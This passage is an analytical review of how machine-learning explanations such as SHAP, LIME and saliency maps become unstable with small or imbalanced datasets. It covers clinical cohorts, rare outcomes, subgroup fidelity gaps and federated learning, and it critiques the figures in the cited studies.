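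According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. In the two-patient example, a ranking that is faithful to each model puts glucose first in one run and insulin first in the other, so it is not stable. A fixed ranking is unfaithful to one of the models, and a ranking that leaves the pair tied is incomplete. In one of the paper's experiments, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds (the numbers that set the random choices).

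### Agreement as the training set grows

If scarcity causes much of the disagreement, explanations should become more alike as the training set grows. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues tested this on five public datasets in *Can we Agree?* (2023). For each dataset, they compared 17 types of model and kept the three that predicted best. They trained these on 16 records, 32, 64 and so on up to the full training set, and used SHAP to explain their predictions for a fixed test set.

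At each size, they trained every model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. They measured agreement within a model by comparing the explanations from these ten runs. They measured agreement between models by comparing each model's explanations with a consensus, the average explanation from all the models at the largest size. Their main measure gives more weight to features with large attributions, so shuffling among unimportant features has little effect.

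The last two columns below give the rank correlation between training size and agreement. A value of 1 would mean that agreement rose with every increase in size.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Within a model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (recidivism) | 18,876 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | 16 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
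| Diabetes | 768 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Student | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Agreement between models increased significantly on COMPAS, Framingham and Diabetes. Poiret and colleagues also report a significant increase in agreement within models on these datasets, but only the COMPAS increase remains significant at the 5% level after their correction for multiple tests. They conclude that explanations from fewer than 128 records vary too much to be reliable, although their closing section gives the limit as 100. They chose both numbers by looking at the curves, without formally testing for a threshold.

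The two exceptions have different causes. The Student task was so easy that the selected models were 96% to 100% accurate, and their explanations agreed from the start. On German Credit, the models never did better than guessing. Their Matthews correlations, which are 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions, were between −0.07 and 0.02.

German Credit also had high agreement at the smallest sizes, when the models predicted poorly. Agreement then fell as the training set grew, and later rose again. Poiret and colleagues compare this to the false confidence of human beginners. A simpler possibility is that models trained on about 14 records all pick up the same accidental pattern, because their ten training sets are nearly identical. Whatever the cause, a clinic with 16 records could rerun its analysis, get the same top features every time and wrongly conclude that they were reliable.

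Two features of the design make the agreement look better than it would be with new patients. First, any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their records. For an estimate that behaves like an average, this overlap makes the typical difference between runs about a third of what two independent samples would produce. Second, the consensus comes from the same dataset, so models trained on nearly all of that data should resemble the consensus even if the consensus is wrong.

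### Cutting records or cutting features

Poor accuracy can come from too few records or from missing information about each patient. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) tested these causes separately in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*. They repeatedly removed either records or features, starting with the most important features, and compared the remaining features' ranking with the original. IEEE Access has since published the study (SysBioBig, *New article published on IEEE Access*).

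Lee and colleagues used the built-in importance scores of random forests, which measure how much the splits on each feature help separate the classes in the training data. These scores rank features for the whole dataset rather than explain individual predictions, so the results may not carry over exactly to SHAP or LIME.

The first experiments used three synthetic datasets, each with 10,000 records and 20 independent features. A weighted sum of the features determined the outcome, with weights proportional to the numbers 1 through 20, so the correct ranking of the features was known. Performance was measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

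As records were cut, the feature-importance ranking deteriorated slowly until the AUC fell to about 0.8, and then quickly. Cutting features hardly changed the order of those that remained, even at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. With only 10 records, the AUC was 0.68 and the importance scores had no clear order. With all the records but only 10 features, the AUC was lower, at 0.62, but the order was clear. A low AUC is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a ranking.

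Across the six medical datasets, which had 198 to 1,569 records, rankings were more stable after cutting features in three and after cutting records in the other three. Only two of the differences were statistically significant. Cutting records did less damage in the data on inflammatory bowel disease, while cutting features did less damage in a dataset on heart abnormalities.

Lee and colleagues attribute the mixed results to interactions between features. If a hospital removes glucose from its data, insulin may become more important because it now stands in for glucose, so the correct ranking changes. When they removed correlated features before the test, the results generally moved in favour of cutting features, which supports their account. However, the true ranking for the medical data is unknown, so they used the ranking from the full dataset as the reference, and one based on 198 patients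 may already be wrong.

They also give a probability argument for why cutting records is so harmful. Suppose two yes-or-no features both raise the risk, one slightly more than the other. Most records cannot show which is stronger, because the patient's other features would lead to the same outcome whichever of the two was present. In a few records, the other features bring the total so close to the threshold that the stronger feature alone would push it over but the weaker one alone would not. The model can learn the order only if the data include at least one of these decisive records with only the stronger feature present and at least one with only the weaker.

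If the features are independent and each is present half the time, a quarter of decisive records are of each kind. With d decisive records, the chance of having both kinds is

g_d = 1 − 2(3/4)^d + (1/2)^d

The second term subtracts the chance of missing each kind. This counts the chance of missing both twice, so the third term adds it back once. With five decisive records, g₅ = 1 − 0.475 + 0.031, or 56%. With ten, g₁₀ is 89%.

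A dataset may have to be large to contain ten decisive records. Lee and colleagues scale all the weights to add up to 1, then use the difference between the two features' weights to approximate the share of records that are decisive. With 20 features whose weights are proportional to 1 to 20, about 1 record in 210 is decisive for features next to each other in the ranking, and about 1 in 21 for features ten places apart. The table gives the resulting chance that a dataset includes both kinds.

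| Records | Features next to each other | Features ten places apart |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 48% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These chances are upper limits, because the argument assumes that the model has already learned the effects of all the other features and that outcomes contain no noise. Correlation between the two features lowers the chances further. At a correlation of 0.8, each kind makes up only 5% of decisive records instead of 25%, and the chance that ten decisive records include both kinds falls from 89% to 15%.

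### Retraining the model and rerunning SHAP

An analyst who gets two different SHAP explanations may not know whether the model or the explanation method caused the difference. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested the two sources separately. In one set of runs, they retrained the model and kept the SHAP settings fixed. In the other, they kept the model and redrew the background dataset of 100 records. They used five random seeds for each set and compared every pair of explanations for the same person.

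The four datasets were Diabetes (392 records), German Credit (988), and two much larger ones on credit and income (45,000 and 45,960). The models were of five types, from single decision trees to neural networks. On the two small datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, though not for every model. On the two large datasets, rerunning SHAP caused more.

This fits the idea that scarce data leave the model undetermined, but Hwang and colleagues do not claim that dataset size caused the difference, and the datasets also differ in their features and outcomes. Part of the pattern may come from the background. Its 100 records are nearly a third of the 313 used for training on Diabetes, so different backgrounds overlap considerably and vary less. The experiment probably understates how undetermined the models are, because every retrained model used the same patients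 and a new sample would add further variation.

How much two explanations disagree also depends on the measure. Suppose the four largest attributions are 0.20 for glucose, 0.06 for BMI, 0.05 for age and 0.04 for insulin, and a second run swaps the last two values. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is only 0.014. But a doctor would notice that insulin has replaced age in the top three.

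Hwang and colleagues compared the distances between explanations with those between randomly generated ones. When they reran SHAP on a fixed model, practically none of the distances exceeded this reference. This test is easy to pass because the lowest reference distance for eight features is about 0.12. For one type of neural network, however, the top three features changed in 30% of comparisons on Diabetes and 49% on the large credit dataset. The top feature changed in 6% of comparisons on Diabetes and 43% on the credit dataset, so the instability on the credit data extended beyond third place.

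Correlations between complete feature rankings can hide disagreement about which features matter most. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models whose accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. Their rankings of 47 features had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because most features hardly mattered in any of the models. The average Jaccard overlap of their top five features was only 0.44.

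Hwang and colleagues found that replacing SHAP's random background with K-means cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs, but often moved the explanations further from those calculated with the full training set. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with K-means backgrounds and 6% with random ones.

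The difference arises because cluster centres leave out the variation within each cluster. This hardly matters in a linear model, since centres weighted by cluster size have nearly the same average as the full data. But a decision tree can give a centre a very different score from the patients it represents. Explanations based on K-means are therefore repeatable, but they can differ from those based on the full data. Hwang and colleagues made this comparison only on Diabetes and the large credit dataset, so their results don't show how often K-means would mislead on other small datasets.

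### Is there a safe number of records?

No fixed threshold, such as 128 records, can apply to every dataset. In the linear example, the variance of the difference between two effects is proportional to 1/(n(1 − ρ)), where n is the number of records and ρ is the correlation between the features. If 128 records were enough to separate the effects of two uncorrelated features, separating the effects of two features with a correlation of 0.95 to the same precision would take 2,560.

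The type of model and its training also matter. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* finds that the instability of individual predictions depends on noise, irrelevant features and the fitting method as well as the number of records. Explanations can also be unstable in datasets far above the threshold. When Meyer and colleagues added a little noise to a credit dataset of 9,871 records and retrained the network, the top three features in a gradient explanation remained the same three, with the same signs, for only 7% of people. With the same amount of noise, the figure was 62% on an income dataset of 32,561 records, but that dataset also had only six features, compared with 23 in the credit data.

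Poiret and colleagues suggest that their method is better used as a kind of power analysis for each dataset. An analyst can train on subsets of increasing size and check whether the explanations have stopped changing. It helps to plot accuracy on held-out patients as well, because explanations of the German Credit models sometimes agreed even when the models predicted no better than chance. The subsets should be separate samples where possible, since overlap exaggerates the agreement.

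Comparing explanations across separate groups of patients works best for hospitals with plenty of records. A hospital with 5,000 patients can see how much the explanations differ between several groups of 500. If it has only 100 patients, it can still compare two groups of 50, but it has no larger sample for checking whether the explanation from all 100 would change with more data.

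## Small clinical cohorts, rare outcomes and small patient groups

A hospital with one small dataset usually can't collect a second to see how much its model would change, but it can estimate this by resampling its own patients. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend doing this for every new clinical prediction model. In their examples, models trained on a few hundred patients often give risk estimates for individual patients that are too unstable to explain.

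### Risks that change with the training patients

The method is called bootstrapping and has four steps:

1. Draw patients at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on this sample, including any selection of variables and tuning.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
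4. Do this at least 200 times, and compare each patient's new risks with the original one.

Riley and Collins applied it to GUSTO-I, a public dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They predicted death from seven variables, such as age and previous heart attacks, using either the full dataset or a random part of it.

| Patients | Deaths | Model | Average change in a patient's risk | Example of one original risk and its range |
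|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | 2,851 | Logistic regression | 0.003 | – |
| 300 | 21 | Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 752 | 53 | Lasso | 0.019 | 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 752 | 53 | Random forest, default settings | 0.047 | 0.1, from 0 to 0.5 |

The average change of 0.03 with 300 patients is small because most patients had a low risk. A patient with an original risk of 0.5 could have been given anything from 0.1 to 0.8. Much of this variation comes from the small number of deaths. A bootstrap sample of 300 patients includes, on average, only 13 of the 21 who died, some of them more than once.

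The size of the change also depends on the model. Limiting the random forest's trees to three levels reduced its average change from 0.047 to 0.019, the same as the lasso's.

A dataset can be large enough to estimate average risk well but too small to estimate individual risks well. In a simulation, Riley and Collins calculated that 385 patients were enough to estimate the population's overall risk to within 0.05, but estimates of individual risk still varied widely. Even with 5,000 patients, someone with a true risk of 0.5 could get an estimate about 0.1 too high or too low.

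They conclude that if a model's predictions are unstable, any attempt to explain it, especially for individual patients, is "futile", and that LIME and SHAP will be unstable too. They didn't run either method, but for SHAP the conclusion follows because the attributions add up to the patient's predicted risk minus the average risk, which is about 0.07 in this dataset. For the patient whose predicted risk ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, they would add up to about 0.03 in one model and 0.73 in another, so at least some of them must change a great deal.

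Explanations can be unstable even when predictions are stable. Riley and Collins note that when predictors are highly correlated, models fitted to resampled data may select different predictors and still estimate similar risks for a patient.

Explaining an unstable model is not futile for every purpose. The explanation can still describe the installed model correctly, and the instability may not change the treatment. For example, Riley and Collins cite a suggestion that the threshold for acting on recurrent blood clots should be a predicted risk between about 0.03 and 0.20, so variation between 0.5 and 1 would rarely affect the decision.

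### Gene rankings that repeat but may be wrong

Cancer datasets often contain more genes than patients, and researchers use explanations to decide which genes to study. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, compared six explanation methods on 15 types of cancer, with 287 to 918 patients for each type and 2,000 genes. For each cancer, they trained 50 neural networks to predict survival, using ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, so each network was trained on a different four-fifths of the patients. They compared the 100 genes that each method ranked highest in each network.

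Two random lists of 100 genes out of 2,000 share an average of five (100 × 100 / 2,000). Zuo and colleagues used the Kuncheva index, which corrects for this:

index = (genes in both lists − 5) / (100 − 5)

An index of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical lists. Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene's values among the patients and measures how much accuracy falls, had a median of about 0.02, or about seven shared genes, two more than chance. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, had a median above 0.41, or about 44 shared genes, for lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer. Even in this favourable case, more than half of the list changed from one network to another. Any two networks shared roughly 60% of their training patients, so lists from networks trained on entirely separate groups of patients would probably agree less.

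Zuo and colleagues blame the failure of permutation importance on correlations between genes, because shuffling one gene creates combinations that never occur in real tumours. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Shuffling one gene out of 2,000 may also affect accuracy so little that noise decides which genes reach the top 100. The networks were not very accurate even before shuffling. Their median C-index, the share of patient pairs whose order of survival a model predicts correctly, was 0.622, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

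Zuo and colleagues also suggest using stability as a practical proxy for biological validity. Networks with more stable explanations tended to have more genes in the top 100 that were individually associated with survival, even after allowing for accuracy. The comparison between methods fits this pattern less well. Permutation importance, the least stable of the six methods, had a median of about 29 such genes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, was the third most stable but had about 26. DeepSHAP had 37.5. If nearly random lists contain 29 survival-related genes, such genes are probably common among the 2,000, and DeepSHAP's advantage is modest.

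The test for survival-related genes used the same cohorts as the networks. A chance pattern in one cohort could therefore give a gene a high rank in most of the 50 networks and also make it pass the test.

A ranking can also be repeatable and wrong for reasons unrelated to sampling. Suppose gene A affects survival, but half the variation in its measured level is laboratory noise. Gene B has no effect on survival, but its precisely measured level has a correlation of 0.9 with the true level of gene A. A linear model trained on unlimited patients would give B more than three times the weight of A, because B's measurement tracks the true level of A more closely than A's own measurement does. Collecting more patients would therefore make the wrong ranking more stable.

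### A melanoma study with 22 positive cases

Atanasescu, Grigorean and colleagues (2026), in *Melanoma Intelligence*, used SHAP and several stability checks on a very small cohort to look for features of melanoma patients associated with cancer in the lymph nodes. Of the 72 patients with a known lymph node result, 22 were positive.

They applied SHAP to a penalised logistic regression with seven predictors, which leaves about three positive cases per predictor, as in the 300-patient heart attack example. Two of the predictors are scores whose formulas were fitted to the same patients' outcomes. The aggressiveness score combines eight tumour features, and the inflammation score combines seven blood measurements. If the 15 coefficients in these formulas are counted too, there is about one positive case per coefficient. A third predictor, the discordance score, measures how far apart a patient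 ranks on the other two scores.

To check stability, Atanasescu and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and recorded how often each predictor was among the three most important.

| Predictor | Share of total SHAP attribution | Samples with the predictor in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour aggressiveness | 35.8% | 100% |
| Discordance | 17.9% | 52% |
| Age | 13.8% | 60% |
| Inflammation | 12.3% | 74% |

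Tumour aggressiveness ranked first in every sample, which is good evidence that it dominates this model. The order below it is much less certain. SHAP ranked discordance second, but discordance reached the top three less often than either age or inflammation. Discordance also had no detectable association with lymph-node cancer once the model included the other predictors. Adding the discordance and inflammation scores to a model based on tumour aggressiveness alone lowered the AUC from 0.889 to 0.879. The fitted model may use discordance, as the SHAP ranking suggests, but this is not evidence that discordance matters in melanoma.

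Atanasescu and colleagues advise caution about the less important predictors and describe the whole framework as exploratory. Their stability checks cover the average ranking over all patients but not the explanation for any one patient, which a doctor would also need. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend reporting bootstrap intervals for individual SHAP values, especially for rare outcomes, but offer no measurements of their own.

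Combining eight tumour features into one score also hides instability, because the score may rank first every time even if the importance of its components is very uncertain. For example, tumour cells had invaded blood or lymph vessels in 10 of the 22 positive patients and 3 of the 50 negative ones. The odds ratio is 13, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 55.

Many individual predictions were uncertain as well. Atanasescu and colleagues used conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, designed here to include the true one 90% of the time. For 34 of the 72 patients, the set included both outcomes. SHAP still produces a full list of attributions for each of these patients, with no indication that the prediction is uncertain.

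The published figures also conflict. In one analysis, all 22 positive patients scored above 58.6 on the tumour aggressiveness score, but in another, two of them scored 53.6 or below. These results cannot both be correct for the same version of the score.

### Large datasets with few cases

A dataset with a million records can still include few patients with the disease being studied. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (Rai, He and colleagues, 2025) studied lung cancer in UK general practice records. Only 8,412 of about 1.4 million patients (0.6%) had the disease.

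They trained models on sets of 13,460 patients and varied the number with lung cancer from half (6,730) to the natural share (82). With 27 features, 82 cases is again about three per feature. They used LIME and SHAP to explain predictions for the same 100 test patients, and compared each model's top ten features with those of the balanced model (6,730 cases).

For both methods, agreement with the balanced model generally fell with the number of cases. With 82 cases, rank agreement was below 10% for all three model types. This measure divides the number of features that hold the same position in both top tens by the number that appear in either list. It is strict, because moving the tenth feature to first place would shift all the others and reduce agreement to zero. Still, two random orderings of 27 features would score about 2%, so agreement below 10% is not far from chance.

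For one patient with lung cancer, LIME's coefficient for age was 0.15 in the balanced model and 0.01 in the model trained on 82 cases. The SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05. Part of the drop is a change of scale rather than a failure. The balanced model was trained on data in which half the patients had cancer, so it predicts much higher risks, which leaves SHAP a larger total to divide among the features.

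The balanced model also can't serve as a correct reference for the others, because its training data misrepresent how common lung cancer is. The number of cases and their proportion changed together, so the design can't separate their effects. A model trained on the full data, with all 6,730 cases and 1.1 million other patients, could help separate them because it would have plenty of cases in their natural proportion. If its explanations resembled those of the balanced model, the shortage of cases would be the likely cause of the disagreement. A second balanced model, trained on different patients, would show how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone.

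The partial dependence plots from Rai and colleagues are better evidence of harm, because epidemiology provides an independent check on them. With the balanced data, an ensemble of boosted trees learned that the risk of lung cancer rises with age. With 82 cases, its curve for age was erratic. A neural network trained on 82 cases predicted the highest risk for former heavy smokers, not current ones. The random forest kept a sensible pattern for both age and smoking. So the explanations changed partly because the shortage of cases had made some of the models worse.

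Explanations agreed less with those from the balanced model for patients both with and without cancer, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. This may be because explanations for both groups depend on the same model, which has to learn from the cancer cases what distinguishes patients with cancer from those without.

### Neighbours for rare cases

Rare outcomes also leave local methods with few nearby cases. If 1% of records are cases and they are evenly spread, a neighbourhood of ten records contains an average of 0.1 cases, so most of the real records near a case belong to the other class.

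Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) examined this outside medicine in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, using a dataset from Poland in which about 1% of the records were frost events. They explained a neural network's predictions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up a feature's gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. To measure robustness, they compared each record's explanation with those of its synthetic neighbours.

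The researchers made neighbours either by adding random noise to every feature or by grouping real records into clusters of about ten and moving each record a little towards the central record of a nearby cluster. Random noise reduced robustness more for frost events than for ordinary days. They attribute this to noise moving the rare records further from realistic weather. Frost events may also lie closer to the model's decision boundary, where its output changes faster.

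With the cluster-based neighbours, explanations of frost events had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with those of their neighbours. This is limited evidence of robustness, because each neighbour moved only about 5% of the way towards the other record. The network had an F1 score of 0.51 for frost events, compared with 1.00 for ordinary days, so many of the robust explanations of supposed frost events may describe false alarms.

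### Explanations for small patient groups

An explanation method may also work less well for some groups of patients than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proposed measuring this with fidelity gaps. For example, if LIME's surrogate agrees with the model's predictions for 95% of men and 90% of women, the gap is five percentage points. In their experiments, gaps remained when they varied LIME's width setting from 0.001 to 20.

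In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues tested possible causes with 20,000 simulated records. They varied one group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, then separately changed how the group's data differed from the rest. The table gives the largest gap they found for each cause, which always occurred with a neural network.

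| Cause | Largest fidelity gap |
|---|---|
| Small share of the training data | 1.6 points |
| A missing variable that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |
| Training data that cover only part of the group's range | 4.5 points |
| A different relationship between a feature and the outcome | 27.6 points |

When the model did not use group membership as a feature, the group's share of the data made almost no difference to the gap. The neural network's gap was 0.19 points at both 5% and 50%, and the logistic regression's was 0.23 at 5% and 0.21 at 50%. The share mattered only when the model used group membership, which had no direct effect on the outcome in this simulation. With few members of the group in the data, the model could more easily learn a false association between membership and the outcome.

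This doesn't show that small groups are safe. Mhasawade and colleagues varied the group's share of the records but kept the total at 20,000. They used 70% of the records for training, so even a 5% share is about 700 people, which is plenty for a model with two or three features. A group of 60 patients with ten features is a much harder case.

The third row of the table, usually called covariate shift, is also closer to scarcity than that name suggests. To create it, the researchers removed all of the group's training records in which one feature was below a threshold. The model then had to extrapolate for group members below that threshold, whose inputs were unsupported points. At the most severe setting, the neural network's gap was 4.46 points if it used group membership and 0.84 if it did not. With the full range of records, both figures were 0.18. A small clinical group could have similar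 holes in its data by chance.

Some of the paper's printed figures need correcting. In the text, the gaps at a 5% share are 0.52 points for the neural network that uses group membership and 1.60 for the logistic regression, and they "drop" to 1.1 and 0.21 at 50%. But 1.1 is higher than 0.52, and elsewhere the paper gives 1.6 as the neural network's maximum. Swapping the two labels at 5% resolves both problems.

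Mhasawade and colleagues also used Adult, a real income dataset, but they confuse two measures when describing the results. For the experiment on differing relationships, they report gaps of 1.5 to 2.5 points between men and women in the text. In their table, these numbers are the largest deviation of either group from the average, and the actual gaps are 4.6 to 7.8 points.

As the share of men in this dataset's training data rose from 5% to 50%, the reported figure for logistic regression fell from 3.77 to 1.40 points in one version and from 2.11 to 1.13 in another. These figures, too, are probably deviations from the average rather than actual gaps, because the plot of actual gaps has a scale from 2 to 12 points. The text contradicts itself about which version used gender. Both figures still fell, so the near-zero effect of group share in the simulation does not hold for all real data.

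A low fidelity gap is also little evidence that the model serves a group well. In the simulation where the groups had different relationships between a feature and the outcome, the gap was only 0.04 points for logistic regression without group membership as an input. LIME could imitate this model almost equally well for both groups because the model was simple, but the model couldn't represent both relationships without that input.

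The predicted risks may also be less stable for one group. Riley and Collins found that the predictions of a lasso model trained on 752 heart attack patients changed across bootstrap samples by an average of 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. They consider the difference small and suggest that it may reflect women's slightly higher predicted risks.

Hospitals would struggle to detect fidelity gaps of a few percentage points in a small group. Suppose a group has 60 patients and the hospital keeps 30% of them, or 18, for testing. If LIME's true fidelity is 90%, the estimate from 18 patients has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Only the 27.6-point gap in the table would be easy to distinguish from sampling error.

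### Saliency maps from small image datasets

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's prediction. In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) tested these maps on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. They trained neural networks on 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 images, starting each network from weights learned on a large collection of ordinary photographs. They then explained the networks' predictions with methods including Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer to produce a heatmap.

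They scored the maps with a deletion test, which hides the regions a map marks as important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A higher score should mean a more faithful map. The scores do not support the abstract's claim that faithfulness collapses as training data become scarce.

| Training images | Grad-CAM score | Gradient SHAP score | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
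| 50 | 0.0064 | −0.0029 | 0.9922 |
| 100 | 0.0269 | −0.0021 | 0.9976 |
| 200 | 0.0028 | −0.0009 | 0.9991 |
| 500 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Grad-CAM scored higher with 50 or 100 images than with 1,000. The likely reason, which Sharma and colleagues recognise, is that a network with a confidence of 0.9999 may remain almost certain after losing a fifth of the important pixels, so the score is close to zero whether the map is good or bad. They attribute the high score at 100 images to randomness in training, but give no results from repeated training runs that could confirm this.

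The researchers' interpretation of individual curves is also questionable. With 50 training images, the network's confidence fell steadily to zero as they hid the regions that SHAP marked as important. In a deletion test, this would normally count as a success, but they treat it as a sign of instability.

The networks with fewer images also received less training. Every network made 32 passes through its data, so the one with 50 images processed 1,600 images in total, while the one with 1,000 processed 32,000. Any difference between them could come from shorter training as well as from fewer patients.

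The example heatmaps do look worse with 50 training images, spreading towards the edges of the X-ray, whereas with 1,000 they concentrate on the central lung area. That fits the idea that scarce data lead a network to rely on irrelevant parts of an image, but a few examples cannot establish it. A better test would train several networks at each dataset size, for the same number of steps, and compare their heatmaps with areas of pneumonia marked by radiologists.

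## When privacy rules keep data apart

Ten hospitals with 500 patients each have 5,000 patients in total, which may be enough to train a good model. But laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limit the transfer of personal data, so each hospital may have access only to its own records. A doctor who has to explain one of the model's predictions then has a tenth of the training data, and that tenth may not resemble the rest.

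### Federated learning and the missing background

Federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016, trains one model on records that never leave their owners. Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, describe its usual form, federated averaging:

1. A central server sends the current model to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a few passes and returns the new weights.
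3. The server averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of records.
4. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model settles.

Every hospital ends up with the same model, but to explain a prediction with SHAP, a hospital also needs a background dataset. Because no hospital holds the combined records, the obvious substitute is each hospital's own patient records.

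Suppose the model is linear and gives age a weight of 0.02 per year. SHAP multiplies this weight by the patient's distance from the background mean, so for a patient of 60, the attribution for age depends on where she asks:

| Background | Mean age | Attribution for age |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | +0.4 |
| Hospital B | 70 | −0.2 |
| Both, if equal in size | 55 | +0.1 |

A patient who visits two hospitals can get contradictory explanations of her score, even when the model, her record and the score are the same at both. Hospital A reports that her age raises her score, and hospital B reports that it lowers it. Each explanation is correct for that hospital's background data, since she is older than most of A's patients and younger than most of B's.

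The gap of 0.6 between the two answers comes from a real difference between the populations, so it would remain even if each hospital had a million records. In a small hospital, there is also sampling error in the background mean.

In *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration*, Bogdanova, Imakura and colleagues (2022) split US census records between two users and got contradictory explanations for the same person. One user had 7,811 records, 90% of them from high earners, and the other had 24,650, 3% of them from high earners. Marital status raised the prediction for that person in the first user's explanation and lowered it by an equal amount in the second's. The researchers designed the split as a worst case and picked the examples by hand, but they also point out that real data holders couldn't compare their explanations to notice the problem.

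### Agreeing on a background

Bogdanova and colleagues' remedy, DC-SHAP, replaces each user's background with a single shared reference. In their system, users compress their records irreversibly before sending them to a central analyst, who trains the model. To align the compressed records, the users share artificial "anchor" data, made of random values within the distribution of the original features. DC-SHAP uses the median of these data as its reference.

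They divided five datasets between two users and compared the users' explanations for the same 50 records. The table gives the typical (root mean square) difference between the two users' attributions.

| Dataset | Features | Own backgrounds | DC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Adult (census) | 12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
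| Heart disease | 13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The disagreement fell by a factor of at least 1.75. Some remains because each user compresses the data differently, so the two users are explaining slightly different models.

Any fixed reference, even an absurd one, would make the hospitals agree, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If the anchor ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their median is about 50, and both hospitals in the earlier example would report +0.2, whereas the value calculated from the combined patients is +0.1.

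In *Federated SHAP*, Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues (2026) have participants send a server only the totals it needs to find 50 cluster centres for the combined data. Every participant then uses these centres as background data. They measured accuracy directly by dividing six tabular datasets among ten simulated participants with different kinds of records and comparing the explanations with those from the full combined training set.

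For Phoneme, a dataset with five features, the typical error per attribution is about 0.04 with the cluster centres and 0.08 with a background of random values. When participants used only their own records, some gave opposite signs to the same feature. The method may do less well with other models. Ducange and colleagues used neural networks, whose outputs usually change more smoothly than those of decision trees, and Hwang and colleagues found that cluster centres could badly distort explanations of decision trees.

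Bonsignori and colleagues object that sharing a reference set with the server is itself a privacy risk. Ducange and colleagues answer that the server receives only aggregates and cannot reconstruct individual records from them. The risk probably depends on cluster size. Their smallest dataset has 927 training records, or fewer than 19 per centre on average, so a centre could nearly copy an unusual record.

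Hospitals can share attributions instead of a background dataset. Each hospital explains the prediction using its own records as the background, and the server averages the results, weighting each hospital by its number of records. This average equals the attribution from the combined background. In the example, +0.4 and −0.2 average to +0.1. The equality holds for any model under the marginal value function, which averages over the background records. However, every hospital has to receive the patient's own record.

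Bonsignori and colleagues weight the participants by the quality of their models and explanations. On five tabular datasets with 12 or 16 participants, one of their weightings always gave explanations more faithful to the model than a plain average did. With 50 to 150 participants, the methods performed about equally. Weighting by quality can move the result away from the combined background, because a hospital with unusual patients may get less weight than its share.

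### Whether federated training changes the model

A shared background cannot help if federated training produces a worse model. In Ducange and colleagues' experiments, federated training usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but on their smallest dataset, of concrete strength, the federated model explained 61% of the variance, compared with 94% for a model trained on pooled records. They consider the gaps too small to affect their conclusions about explanations. That is reasonable for comparing backgrounds, since they used every background to explain the same federated model, but an engineer would learn much less about concrete from that model than from the one trained on pooled records.

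*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes "explanation drift", in which participants get identical predictions that rely on different features. But in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), moderate differences between participants' data improved the Grad-CAM heatmaps, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They trained networks to detect faked videos, with five participants holding different mixtures of fakes. They suggest that averaging the participants' weights makes the network less likely to rely on quirks of one dataset. The benefit may not carry over to hospitals with a few hundred patients each, whose local models could be too poor for averaging to help.

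### What differential privacy costs a small dataset

Federated learning keeps the records in place, but the trained weights and the explanations can still carry information about individuals. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

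A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

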